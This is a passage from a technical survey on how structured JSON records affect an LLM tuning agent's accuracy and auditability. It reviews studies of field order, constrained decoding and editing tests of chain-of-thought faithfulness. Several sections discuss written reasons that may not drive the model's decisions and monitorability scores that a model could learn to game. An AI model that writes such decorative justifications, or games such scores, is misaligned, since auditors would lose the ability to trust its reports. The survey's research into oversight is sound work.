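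Jo changed all of these things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. Jo lists moving the template within the prompt as future work. The experiment does show that a template can work perfectly in a short prompt and fail in the prompt a company actually uses, so developers should test a schema in the full prompt they plan to use. Jo now says that the first study's estimates of what each layer contributed apply only to simple prompts.

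### Models that do not write from left to right

Masked diffusion language models start with a reply made up entirely of blanks and predict all of them at once. They keep the predictions with the highest confidence, then repeat the process for the remaining blanks. A field at the top of the reply can therefore be filled in last.

Yu and colleagues tested what this does to answer-first prompts. They wrote 1,000 problems in which a model has to find three or four numbers hidden in a long passage and put them into a formula:

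| Model | Reasons first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, which writes left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, forced to fill the blanks left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

LLaDA settled its answer after about 10 of 256 steps on the simplest formula and after about 203 on the hardest, even though the answer came at the start of the reply. Yu and colleagues argue that the model has low confidence in hard answers, so it settles them only after working out the reasoning. The delay alone doesn't produce a correct answer, since LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest problems. Writing order also explains only part of the difference between the models. Even when forced to write from left to right, LLaDA lost 17 points from answering first, while Qwen lost 62.

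Dream-7B, a diffusion model derived from a left-to-right model, lacks this robustness. It lost 46% of its accuracy on school maths problems when it had to answer first.

All three rows still favour putting the reasons first, so a builder has no cause to change the order. The results matter more to an auditor, because the position of a field in a diffusion model's record shows little about when the model fixed its content. To show that, the program would have to save the step at which each field settled.

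### Reasoning before the record begins

Even when a left-to-right model writes its reasons before its decision, the reasons may have no effect on the decision, because the prompt may already have determined it. In Naphade and colleagues' system, for example, the prompt includes a "Latest Analysis" that recommends a change before the optimising call writes anything. The model may then produce evidence, a diagnosis and options that lead up to that change.

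This problem is greater with models that write a long chain of thought before the visible reply. Such a model might choose 0.006 in that chain of thought, then fill in the five fields in order as if it were still deciding. The order of the fields would then reflect only how the model presented its choice. Jo's second experiment doesn't cover this case, because setting the temperature switched off the model's extended thinking. With thinking on, an instruction to answer first might do much less damage, since the model could work out the requirement before starting its visible answer.

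To audit such a system, a developer needs to save the earlier reasoning as well as the record. This isn't always possible, because chat products often summarise the reasoning or hide parts of it, as Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Chain Breaks*. Even the full reasoning can be hard to audit. In their study, nine experienced users of reasoning models were given a chain of thought that contained errors, and four reported that they couldn't trace its premises to its conclusions. Others complained about its length and repetition. A short record with numbered references is much easier to follow, but it may not match the earlier reasoning. A developer can test directly whether a field matters by editing it and seeing whether the decision changes, which a later section covers.

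### Scoring legibility and coverage

Before asking people to read hundreds of records, a developer can have a second language model score them. Emmons and colleagues published the full prompt for their scorer, including worked examples. They involve a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4, and the final answer is always 5 for the longest side:

| Reasoning before the answer | Legibility (0–4) | Coverage (0–4) |
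|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| The same arithmetic without the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| A daydream in which the numbers appear as clouds | 2 | 2 |
| A complete solution, then an invented law and a different result | 4 | 4 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by four turns a score into a percentage. The fifth example gets full marks because the necessary reasoning appears somewhere in the text, even though later text contradicts it. An auditor therefore needs to check separately that the decision agrees with the reasons. The scorer also gives full coverage when a model's output openly includes a statement that its answer to a multiple-choice question was a guess, because no reasoning is missing.

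On these scales, the original tuning record would get 4 for legibility and perhaps 2 or 3 for coverage. The longer record covers more. It includes a case for each of the three options but no explanation of why B is better than A or C. A "comparison" field before the decision would fill that gap. Neither score would change if the model wrote the decision first.

Emmons and colleagues could limit their test to correct answers, but a choice of learning rate has no correct answer when the model makes it, so a developer would have to score every record and track how the average changes with the prompt. Small changes mean little, since Qwen3's legibility fell from 97.3% to 93.6% on the same task suite when the researchers replaced one scoring model with another. They advise against using the scores as a training objective, because a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.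 Repeatedly rewriting a prompt to raise its score carries a similar risk.

### Whether readers find more errors

Better scores from a language model don't establish that people will catch more mistakes. Schröppel tested this with 80 online participants, who each checked four answers to school maths problems. Two of the answers were right and two were wrong. One group saw reasoning in the labelled and linked format, while the other saw an ordinary chain of thought:

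| Measure | Labelled and linked | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |

The differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant, but those in trust and accuracy were not. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%, so neither group did very well. The published figures imply that only 13 of the 37 people with the structured format correctly recognised at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08 by Fisher's exact test), but it gives no sign that the structure helped. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, as the structured answers were about three times as long.

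In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) found clearer benefits for comprehension. Their system, ReTrace, uses a language model to divide a long chain of thought into phases, such as exploring a solution and verifying it, and displays each phase with a summary. Readers can click through to the original text. Eighteen participants each examined three chains of thought, one as raw text and one in each of two versions of the display. Participants' summaries of the model's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1.0 with the raw text. They also found the displays easier to use, and all but one preferred them.

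Neither display made participants better at judging the answer. With the raw text, 17 of 18 correctly judged whether the model's answer was right, compared with 17 and 16 with the two displays. Most were confident in every condition, and the time they took did not differ significantly. The problems were too easy to show much advantage, since one required only adding 48 and half of 48. A display that helps people describe how a model worked may still help an auditor, but this experiment can't show that it helps people find errors.

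*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that participants could follow explanations written after the fact more easily than the raw chains of thought from the model DeepSeek-R1. A developer who wants to see a model's reasoning, but chooses a format by asking readers which one they like, could easily end up with after-the-fact justifications instead.

The most direct test of error-finding comes from Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. Fifty participants compared six formats of reasoning, all generated by GPT-5. Some of the texts were correct, and others contained a single error that the researchers had inserted. These are the results for four of the formats:

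| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct text | Errors correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain reasoning was the best format for finding errors. Participants were almost as willing to rely on the planned format (3.88 out of 5, against 4.04), although they located far fewer of its errors. The false-alarm rates are less certain because each participant judged each format only once, and only some of those texts were correct. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% therefore probably reflects the answers of a few people. Participants preferred plans to plain text by two votes.

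These studies used maths, logic and factual questions, which a reader can often solve independently. Readers can do this less with a tuning record, because nobody knows the best learning rate in advance. The studies are still a reason to keep the visible record short and to add a field only if a program or a reader will use it for a specific check.

They also don't show which errors people miss. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one moral judgement by a model about a pictured scene, together with the model's reasoning. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% said it contained an error. The figure was 66% when it included an invented detail, 39% when it left out an important step, and 16% when it had no error. Trust was closely linked to whether people agreed with the verdict. Confident wording cut the odds that people would report an error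 by about two-fifths, but had no clear effect on their trust.

The overlooked batch size in the running example is an omission of this kind. With a free-text reason, a reader has to notice that something is missing. The "changed" list turns the same mistake into a false statement, because listing only the learning rate for trials 2 and 3 contradicts the log, and a program can flag the contradiction. This check works only for facts in the log, so it would not reveal whether the role line influenced the choice of batch size.

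## What a fixed format costs in accuracy

The five-field record gives a reader more to check, but having to write it could make the model's decision worse. The model has to get every brace, quotation mark and field name right while it is still working on the problem, and a badly chosen schema may leave no room to work through it. Several studies from 2026 measured the loss in accuracy. Their results differ on its size and even its cause, partly because a developer can get a fixed format in two ways.

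### Requesting a format and enforcing it

The simpler way is to describe the format in the prompt, as the running example does, and rely on the model to follow it. The other way is constrained decoding, which prevents the model from breaking the format. At each step of generation, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program works out from the schema which tokens could still lead to a valid reply, blocks the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

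q(xₜ) = p(xₜ) × [1 if xₜ is allowed, otherwise 0] / Zₜ

Here p is the model's probability for token xₜ given the text so far, q is the probability after blocking, and Zₜ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Developers who enforce a format normally also request it in the prompt.

Blocking tokens one at a time can distort the choice among complete outputs. Suppose the model writes a batch size digit by digit, and the schema allows 16, 32, 64 and 128. The model starts with 1 (probability 0.6) or 6 (0.4). After 6, it always writes 4. After 1, it writes 0 (0.90), leading to 100, which the schema doesn't allow; 2 (0.08), leading to 128; or 6 (0.02), giving 16.

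| Batch size | Model's own probability | If a program discards invalid replies and asks again | If the decoder blocks tokens one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| 128 | 4.8% | 10% | 48% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3% | 12% |

Among the allowed sizes, the model clearly favours 64. But the decoder can't block the first digit 1, because two allowed sizes begin with it. It blocks the 0 that follows, and the model then has to complete a number it had hardly considered. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula for a complete valid output z:

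q(z) = p(z) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens. On the way to 128, Z₂ is only 0.10, so blocking makes 128 ten times as likely. On the way to 64, every Z is 1 and nothing changes. Discarding invalid replies would avoid the distortion, but it is slow when valid replies are rare.

### From a general loss to heavy schemas

The dispute goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024), which reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter restrictions caused larger losses. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) later found mistakes in the earlier paper's prompts. Some told the model to pick one of "four choices" but listed seven, and some of the worked examples came from an unrelated task. The 2024 figures are therefore unreliable, although the effect could still be real.

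In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran a much broader test. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, and had them answer in free text and in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). The six open models provided 144 comparisons with free text, half of them with the format enforced. Accuracy differed significantly in 76 comparisons, and in 72 of those the format lowered it. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

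Asking for a fixed format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Formatted replies were usually shorter than free-text replies to the same question, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Accuracy probably falls because the model writes less of its reasoning when asked for JSON.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt included format instructions, and sometimes gained some. Enforcing the format had less predictable effects. GPT-5.4 nano's maths score did not fall with enforced JSON, but it fell by 59 points with enforced XML because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

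Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the cost depends on how much the schema demands and how close the model already is to its limits. On 100 hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text. It scored 51% in the provider's JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields, and 34% when the prompt described a long schema with fields for known values, approach, verified steps and so on. Fan also varied the schema across models:

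| Schema requested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free text) | 56.3% | 59.0% | 86.0% |
| Answer only | 17.0% | 53.7% | 89.7% |
| One reasoning field and the answer | 58.7% | 58.3% | 90.3% |
| A list of steps and the answer | 54.3% | 47.1% | 86.0% |
| Long nested schema | 42.3% | 36.3% | 55.3% |

A single reasoning field reduced accuracy little or not at all. Removing it severely reduced GPT-4o's accuracy, probably because the model then answered without working through the problem. The long schema lowered accuracy for all three models. Part of that drop comes from the extra analysis the schema requires, so Fan also tested the same analysis in ordinary prose. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% when simply told to think step by step, 53.7% with the detailed analysis in prose and 34.3% with it in JSON. About a third of the loss therefore came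 from the extra analysis, and the rest from having to write it in JSON.

Haiku's drop, which seems to contradict *The Format Tax*, came mostly from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. Almost half of its replies with the long schema reached that limit. When Fan raised it to 8,192, the limit that Lee and colleagues used, the loss shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one.

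Fan reports that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost no accuracy with the long schema. However, when Fan reran that condition later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, but whatever the cause, a developer could not have relied on the first result.

### Whether enforcement helps or harms

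*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that enforcement can't lower the probability of a correct answer that the schema allows, provided the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. In the formula for complete outputs, no Z can exceed 1, so dividing by the Z values can't lower the probability of an allowed output. In the batch-size example, the probability of 64 stays at 40%.

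The proof compares enforcement with taking the model's first reply and marking it wrong if the format is invalid. A program that asked again after each invalid reply would get 64 in 87% of cases, so enforcement can still be worse than a realistic alternative. The proof also doesn't cover reasoning inside the JSON object, where blocking may change the reasoning.

In the experiments, prompts with enforcement were at least as accurate as the same prompts without it. Some gains were very large. Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7% on school maths problems, but only because almost none of its unenforced replies parsed. Nguyen and colleagues count a reply as wrong if the model wraps valid JSON in a Markdown code block, which they acknowledge may seem harsh. Where a model already followed the format, enforcing the structure alone changed little or nothing.

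Restricting the values helped more than enforcing the structure. When asked to join the last letters of four names, Llama-3-8B got 53.6% right if it reasoned freely and then wrote its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON structure did not change the score, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. The equivalent in tuning is a list of allowed batch sizes, which would have ruled out the batch size of 96 that GPT-4 chose in the AgentHPO log.

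Two other studies found enforcement to be the main cost. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three models on 200 school maths problems with five random seeds, and Reddy and colleagues tested six on competition problems. These are Verma's results and half of Reddy and colleagues':

| Model | Task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | School maths | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
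| gpt-oss-20b | School maths | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Competition maths | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Competition maths | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Competition maths | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

Verma concludes that the decoder causes the loss in accuracy and that requesting the format causes almost none. The evidence for a large loss comes from one older model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell by 25.3 points. That figure isn't a fixed property of the model, because it scored 80.9% when Reddy and colleagues enforced JSON on problems from the same school maths benchmark. The two enforced runs differ by more than 25 points, and most of that gap must come from the prompt, the schema or the software.

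### What could reconcile the results

Scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if the format was broken. By that standard, the open models scored 57.3% when the prompt only requested a format and 55.7% when the format was enforced. But only 55.7% of the unenforced replies had a valid format, compared with 92.2% of the enforced ones. If valid and invalid replies were correct equally often, counting every invalid reply as wrong would give about 32% without enforcement and 51% with it, which would strongly favor enforcement.

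The schema also determines whether the model can reason before it answers. In a worked example from Reddy and colleagues, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, and the schema's only field is "answer". With enforcement, the model has to answer immediately and writes 27 instead of 14. Without enforcement, a model can ignore the requested format at first, work through the problem and add the JSON at the end. Blaming the decoder for the difference would be a mistake, because the loss comes from having no place to reason. The same problem could explain the large drops on competition maths, but it fits Verma's results less well, since Qwen3-8B would struggle to reach 93.9% under the same schema without writing out any steps.

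Token limits can also produce what looks like a format effect. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B's free-text accuracy was 27.2%, far below its usual 92% or so, because the model wrote long chains of thought and ran out of tokens before answering. Turning thinking off fixed the problem.

The loss also depends on the model, and most of the models tested are small or old. Results from the newest closed models suggest that a simple JSON request now causes only a small loss. They are weaker evidence that the loss will be small with a long schema, a difficult decision or a small local model like the ones Naphade and colleagues used for tuning.

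### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model finish reasoning in free text before it writes the record. A developer can do this with two calls, one that asks for a decision without mentioning the format and a second that converts the reply into the record. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with writing in the format directly, and lowered it in only two. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from losses of 6 or 7 points on the three tasks to gains of 1 or 2.

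Turning on the model's own thinking mode improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons but worsened them in 11. It did not remove the loss on writing tasks.

A single call can also be enough. Fan's prompt asked the model to think freely and then write JSON in the same reply. The share of the loss that this recovered is

recovery = (delayed format − immediate format) / (free text − immediate format)

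GPT-4o-mini's three scores were 56.7%, 37.4% and 59.6%, so the first recovered 87% of the gap between the other two. For Haiku, the recovery was 80%, although a higher token limit would have recovered about as much.

*Thinking Before Constraining* describes a way to guarantee the format within one call. The model writes freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, after which the decoder blocks any token that would break the format. This adds 5 to 20 tokens. The trigger must be a token the model won't produce partway through its reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues included the opening brace as a trigger, the switch sometimes came too early and maths accuracy fell sharply. Using only the token that normally ends a reply nearly eliminated the problem.

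In their later study, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% on the last-letter task when it reasoned inside enforced JSON and 65.2% when it reasoned freely before switching to JSON. But the larger Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON, at 79.6% against 76.4%.

Attempts to recover the lost accuracy can also fall well short. Reddy and colleagues had the model write a free draft first, then enforced the format with the draft in the prompt. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on competition maths from 47.6% to 58.6%, which is only about two-fifths of the way back to the 76.0% it scored with free text.

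For hyperparameter tuning, the extra time hardly matters. A second call roughly doubles the tokens per decision, and enforcing the format slowed token generation by 5% to 21% in Verma's tests, but both delays are small compared with a training run that takes hours.

### What happens to the record

The two-call remedy makes the model's decision harder to audit, because the second call fills the "evidence" and "diagnosis" fields by rewriting reasoning from the first reply. It may leave out an uncertainty, remove a contradiction or add a comparison that the first reply never made.

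Enforcing the format can even change the decision. In one case from *Constrained Decoding*, the model listed the last letters o, y, a and a, but gave "oya" as the final answer. The schema required four letters, so the enforced answer was "oyaa", which happened to correct the mistake. In tuning, a model's reasoning might support a batch size of 96 when the decoder blocks that value, so the output is 64 instead. The recorded reasoning would then not match the recorded decision.

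The developer should therefore save the free text, the prompt for the second call and the final record. If the free text ends with a plain line of settings, a program can compare that line with the record and stop the run when they differ. An auditor should read the free text first, because the model made its decision there. The reasons stated there may still not be what produced the decision, and checking that requires the tests in the next section.

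### Measuring the cost on one's own task

The published figures range from a small gain to a loss of more than 25 points, so a developer needs a measurement on the actual task, with the actual model, prompt and schema. The basic method is to run the same cases in several versions:

| Version | What to compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, asking for the same analysis as the schema | A second run of itself | Ordinary variation between runs |
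| Format requested | Free text | The cost of the request |
| Format requested and enforced | Format requested | The cost or benefit of enforcement |
| Free reasoning, then the format | Free text | The loss that remains after the remedy |

In *The Format Tax*, models gave wrong answers in a format to about a quarter of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. With only one reply per question, some of those answers would have changed even without the format. The second run of the free-text version controls for this, as the extra runs without memory do in the study of wrong lessons.

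For tuning, the developer first has to create an answer key by training every combination on a small grid, such as five learning rates with four batch sizes. Each case then shows the model four of those trials and asks it to choose from the remaining 16 combinations. A lookup gives the accuracy of whatever it chooses. If sᵢ is that accuracy in case i, the average cost over n cases is

cost = (1/n) × Σ [sᵢ(free text) − sᵢ(format)]

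Cases from one grid share the same training task and may all favour the same settings, so several small grids are better than one large one.

Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems and found that accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. When each answer is either right or wrong, only the problems where the two formats give different results help show whether format affects accuracy. The model solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, each of those 13 would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. With twice as many problems and the same proportions, that probability would fall below 1%. A developer who wants to detect a five-point loss should therefore plan to test a few hundred cases.

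Besides its score, each reply's log entry needs to record whether the reply reached the token limit, whether it was valid, and whether a program or a person judged it correct after ignoring any formatting errors. Replies that are valid but wrong should be counted separately, because a parser won't detect them. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned requests into calendar entries. Every reply was valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Every wrong entry had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Counting errors by field would show the developer that the problem was in the duration field, while a log that tracked only validity would show 100% with and without enforcement.

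## Testing whether the recorded reasons determine the decision

An *editing test* might show whether the reasons in a record led to the decision or the model wrote them to match it, which a developer can't tell by reading the record. The developer keeps the prompt fixed, alters part of the reasons and has the model decide again from the altered text. If the reasons determine the decision, it should change in the way the edit implies.

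*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest test, which is to replace a statement in the reasoning with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant to it. Few researchers check this. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and in 21.7% of them a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of what the model computes.

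Models often reach correct answers despite faulty steps in their reasoning, even when no one has edited it. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each reasoning step against a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still ended in the correct answer. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value of 13 without comment. The faulty step evidently didn't determine the answer, but such cases don't show what did.

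In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short and inserting mistakes into it. With free text, however, it is often unclear which answer an altered sentence should lead to, so a changed answer may only mean that the edit confused the model.

### Tasks where an edit has a known consequence

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing four tasks in which the model first fills in an *intermediate structure*, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule converts that structure into the decision:

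| Task | Intermediate structure | Decision | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | True/False checklist for a student's chemistry answer | Grade, equal to the number of items marked True | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC | Yes/no answers to questions about a claim | Claim supported or refuted | Flip the answers |
| TabFact | Query over a table | Statement true or false | Change a column or an operator |
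| CRUXEval | Line-by-line trace of a short program | The program's output | Change the value of a variable |

The researchers tested twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Each model read the input, filled in the structure and made its decision. The researchers then compared each structure with a reference version. They replaced incorrect structures with the correct version (a *correction*) and put an error into correct ones (a *counterfactual edit*). They placed the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, below the unchanged input, so the model only had to write the decision. A program worked out which decision the edited structure implied.

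In one chemistry case, a student had explained why removing each further electron from silicon takes more energy. Qwen3-8B marked seven of the eight checklist items True and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item to False, and the model lowered the grade to 6, as it should have.

For another student's answer to the same question, the model filled in the checklist incorrectly and gave a grade of 6. Somov and colleagues describe this checklist as supporting a 6, but it has only four items marked True, so the grade did not match the checklist. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, with two items marked True, the model gave a matching grade of 2.

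### Agreement before the edit, and in both rounds

Somov and colleagues measure two things:

B = share of cases where the first decision matches the model's own structure

S = share of cases where the first decision matches the original structure and the second matches the edited one

gap = B − S

Suppose a model grades ten answers. In eight cases the grade equals the number of items it marked True, so B = 0.8. After the edits, the grade matches the new count in five of those eight cases, and the model repeats its old grade in the other three, so S = 0.5 and the gap is 0.3. Someone who read only the original records could not tell which three of the eight consistent cases had grades that the checklist did not control. The two cases that disagreed at the start can't count towards S, even if the model follows the edit, as it did with the corrected silicon checklist.

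A gap can also arise when the model relies on the structure every time. A model that always counts from the checklist but miscounts at random one time in five would have B = 0.8 and S = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a gap of 0.16. The share of second decisions that match the edited structure, regardless of the first result, helps distinguish this model from one that sticks to its old decisions. Random slips would leave that share about equal to B, but sticking to old decisions would lower it.

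### What the edits changed

These are averages over the twelve models, calculated from the results for each model (the gaps use unrounded figures):

| Task | Match before the edit (B) | Match after the edit | Match both times (S) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

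Somov and colleagues conclude that these structures influence a model's decision as context but are not a reliable basis for it. The evidence for this differs a lot between tasks.

It is weakest for RiceChem, where decisions matched the checklist nearly as often after the edit as before. If each model made random errors at the rate its first decisions suggest, the average gap would be about 19 points, close to the actual 18. When a program did the counting, the gap almost disappeared for all but the smallest models, a result covered in a later section. The models also had no easy alternative to using the checklist, since they gave the right grade only 27% of the time without one.

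CRUXEval provides much stronger evidence. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own traces in 74% of cases before the edit and only 17% afterwards, a drop too large to come from random slips. Within the Qwen family, the drop grew from 13 points for the smallest model to 58 for the largest. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model with better coding skills needs the trace less because it can work out the output directly from the program. Model size doesn't fully explain the drop, since it was only 17 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

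On AVeriTeC, the models judged 82% of claims correctly without filling in any checklist, which is consistent with the same explanation. But the published instructions don't specify how the yes/no answers combine into a verdict, so a model could base its verdict on the edited checklist and still differ from the verdict the researchers' rule produces.

On TabFact, models' verdicts matched their own queries only 29% of the time before the edits, which left little agreement to lose, so the small gap is not a sign of faithfulness. Some zeros may also be formatting failures. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0% on this task before and after the edits, which is hard to explain for a true-or-false verdict unless the program couldn't read the replies.

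In most comparisons, models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Adding an error to a correct structure was more likely to make the decision wrong than repairing a faulty structure was to make it right. However, the researchers could make corrections only where the model had got the structure wrong, so those cases were probably harder. A fair comparison would need both kinds of edit on cases of similar difficulty. If the difference remained, it would be a problem for anyone who plans to fix a model's records by hand.

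### Stronger instructions and extra training

A model might reject an edited structure because it looks like a mistake. Somov and colleagues therefore tried warning the models that someone might have altered the structure and telling them to trust it over the original input. The strongest version of this instruction called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH".

On average this helped a little. With the strongest wording, S rose from 46% to 48% on RiceChem and from 46% to 51% on AVeriTeC. The effect varied widely between models. On AVeriTeC, Qwen3-32B improved from 50% to 76% and Llama-3.1-70B from 59% to 75%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 31% to 21%. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-8B stayed at 30% whatever the wording. A developer could reasonably try such an instruction with a large model, but would have to measure the result.

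The researchers also trained two models on pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply followed the edited structure and the rejected one kept the old decision. These are the values of S before and after training:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52% → 73% | 27% → 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 31% → 29% | 26% → 29% |
| TabFact | 19% → 26% | 17% → 18% |
| CRUXEval | 30% → 37% | 22% → 34% |

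Llama's gain on CRUXEval is uncertain because its results varied widely between training runs. The AVeriTeC result for Qwen should worry an auditor most. Training raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% and the share of decisions that matched its own checklist from 72% to 93%. Training did not improve S, so the gap widened from 41 points to 64, and the checklist had no more control over the verdict than before.

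Asking the model to justify each step doesn't seem to help either. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured *step necessity*, the share of reasoning sentences whose deletion changes the answer. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether 100 film reviews were positive or negative, first with a standard prompt and then with an instruction to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote more steps (17.6 on average, up from 12.3), but step necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

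Even that small rise may be noise, because the paper also reports 10.8% and 11.9% for the same model and task with ordinary prompts. Adding a field for "why this evidence matters" to a tuning schema would probably have a similar effect, giving the reader more text without making the decision depend on it.

### Easy and hard decisions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, argue that written reasoning matters more when the task is hard for the model. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue:

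| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers changed numbers and operators in the school maths problems, but inserted false claims in the other two sets, such as a statement ruling out the correct option. So they also tested the missing combinations. False claims in school maths problems led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems from the difficult set did so 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty therefore seems to matter more than the kind of alteration.

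The automatic labels' figure of 44% for difficult reasoning is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the difficult reasoning cases, 15% of the exam questions and 0% of the school maths problems. The order of the three sets was the same as with the automatic labels.

A wrong answer is also weaker evidence than Somov and colleagues' measure, because a model that can barely solve a problem might fail after any disturbance. However, Jia and Mu found that incorrect continuations reused more words from the altered step, which suggests that the model usually followed the error rather than failing because of the disturbance alone.

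In this context, a task is easy if the model can answer it without its written reasoning. Choosing a learning rate is easy in this sense because the model can always name a plausible value, such as 0.006, even though finding the best one is hard. Jia and Mu's results would then suggest that tuning records have little influence, but none of these studies tested tuning.

### How editing tests can mislead

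Many worked solutions in maths benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows that this line can account for most of the effect in an editing test. Corrupting the final third of such solutions reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce it. Someone running a test like Lanham and colleagues' would conclude that the last reasoning steps matter most.

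Garcia then removed only the answer line and left all the reasoning in place. The same corruption now lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%, compared with 76 points when the answer line was present, because the model had mostly been copying the final answer from that line. Corrupting the middle third did slightly more harm, lowering accuracy by about 6 points.

Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. These are the shares of correct answers over 300 problems per cell:

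| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

When the answer line was correct, corrupting the reasoning lowered the score by only five points. The answer's position also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came last, but 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question.

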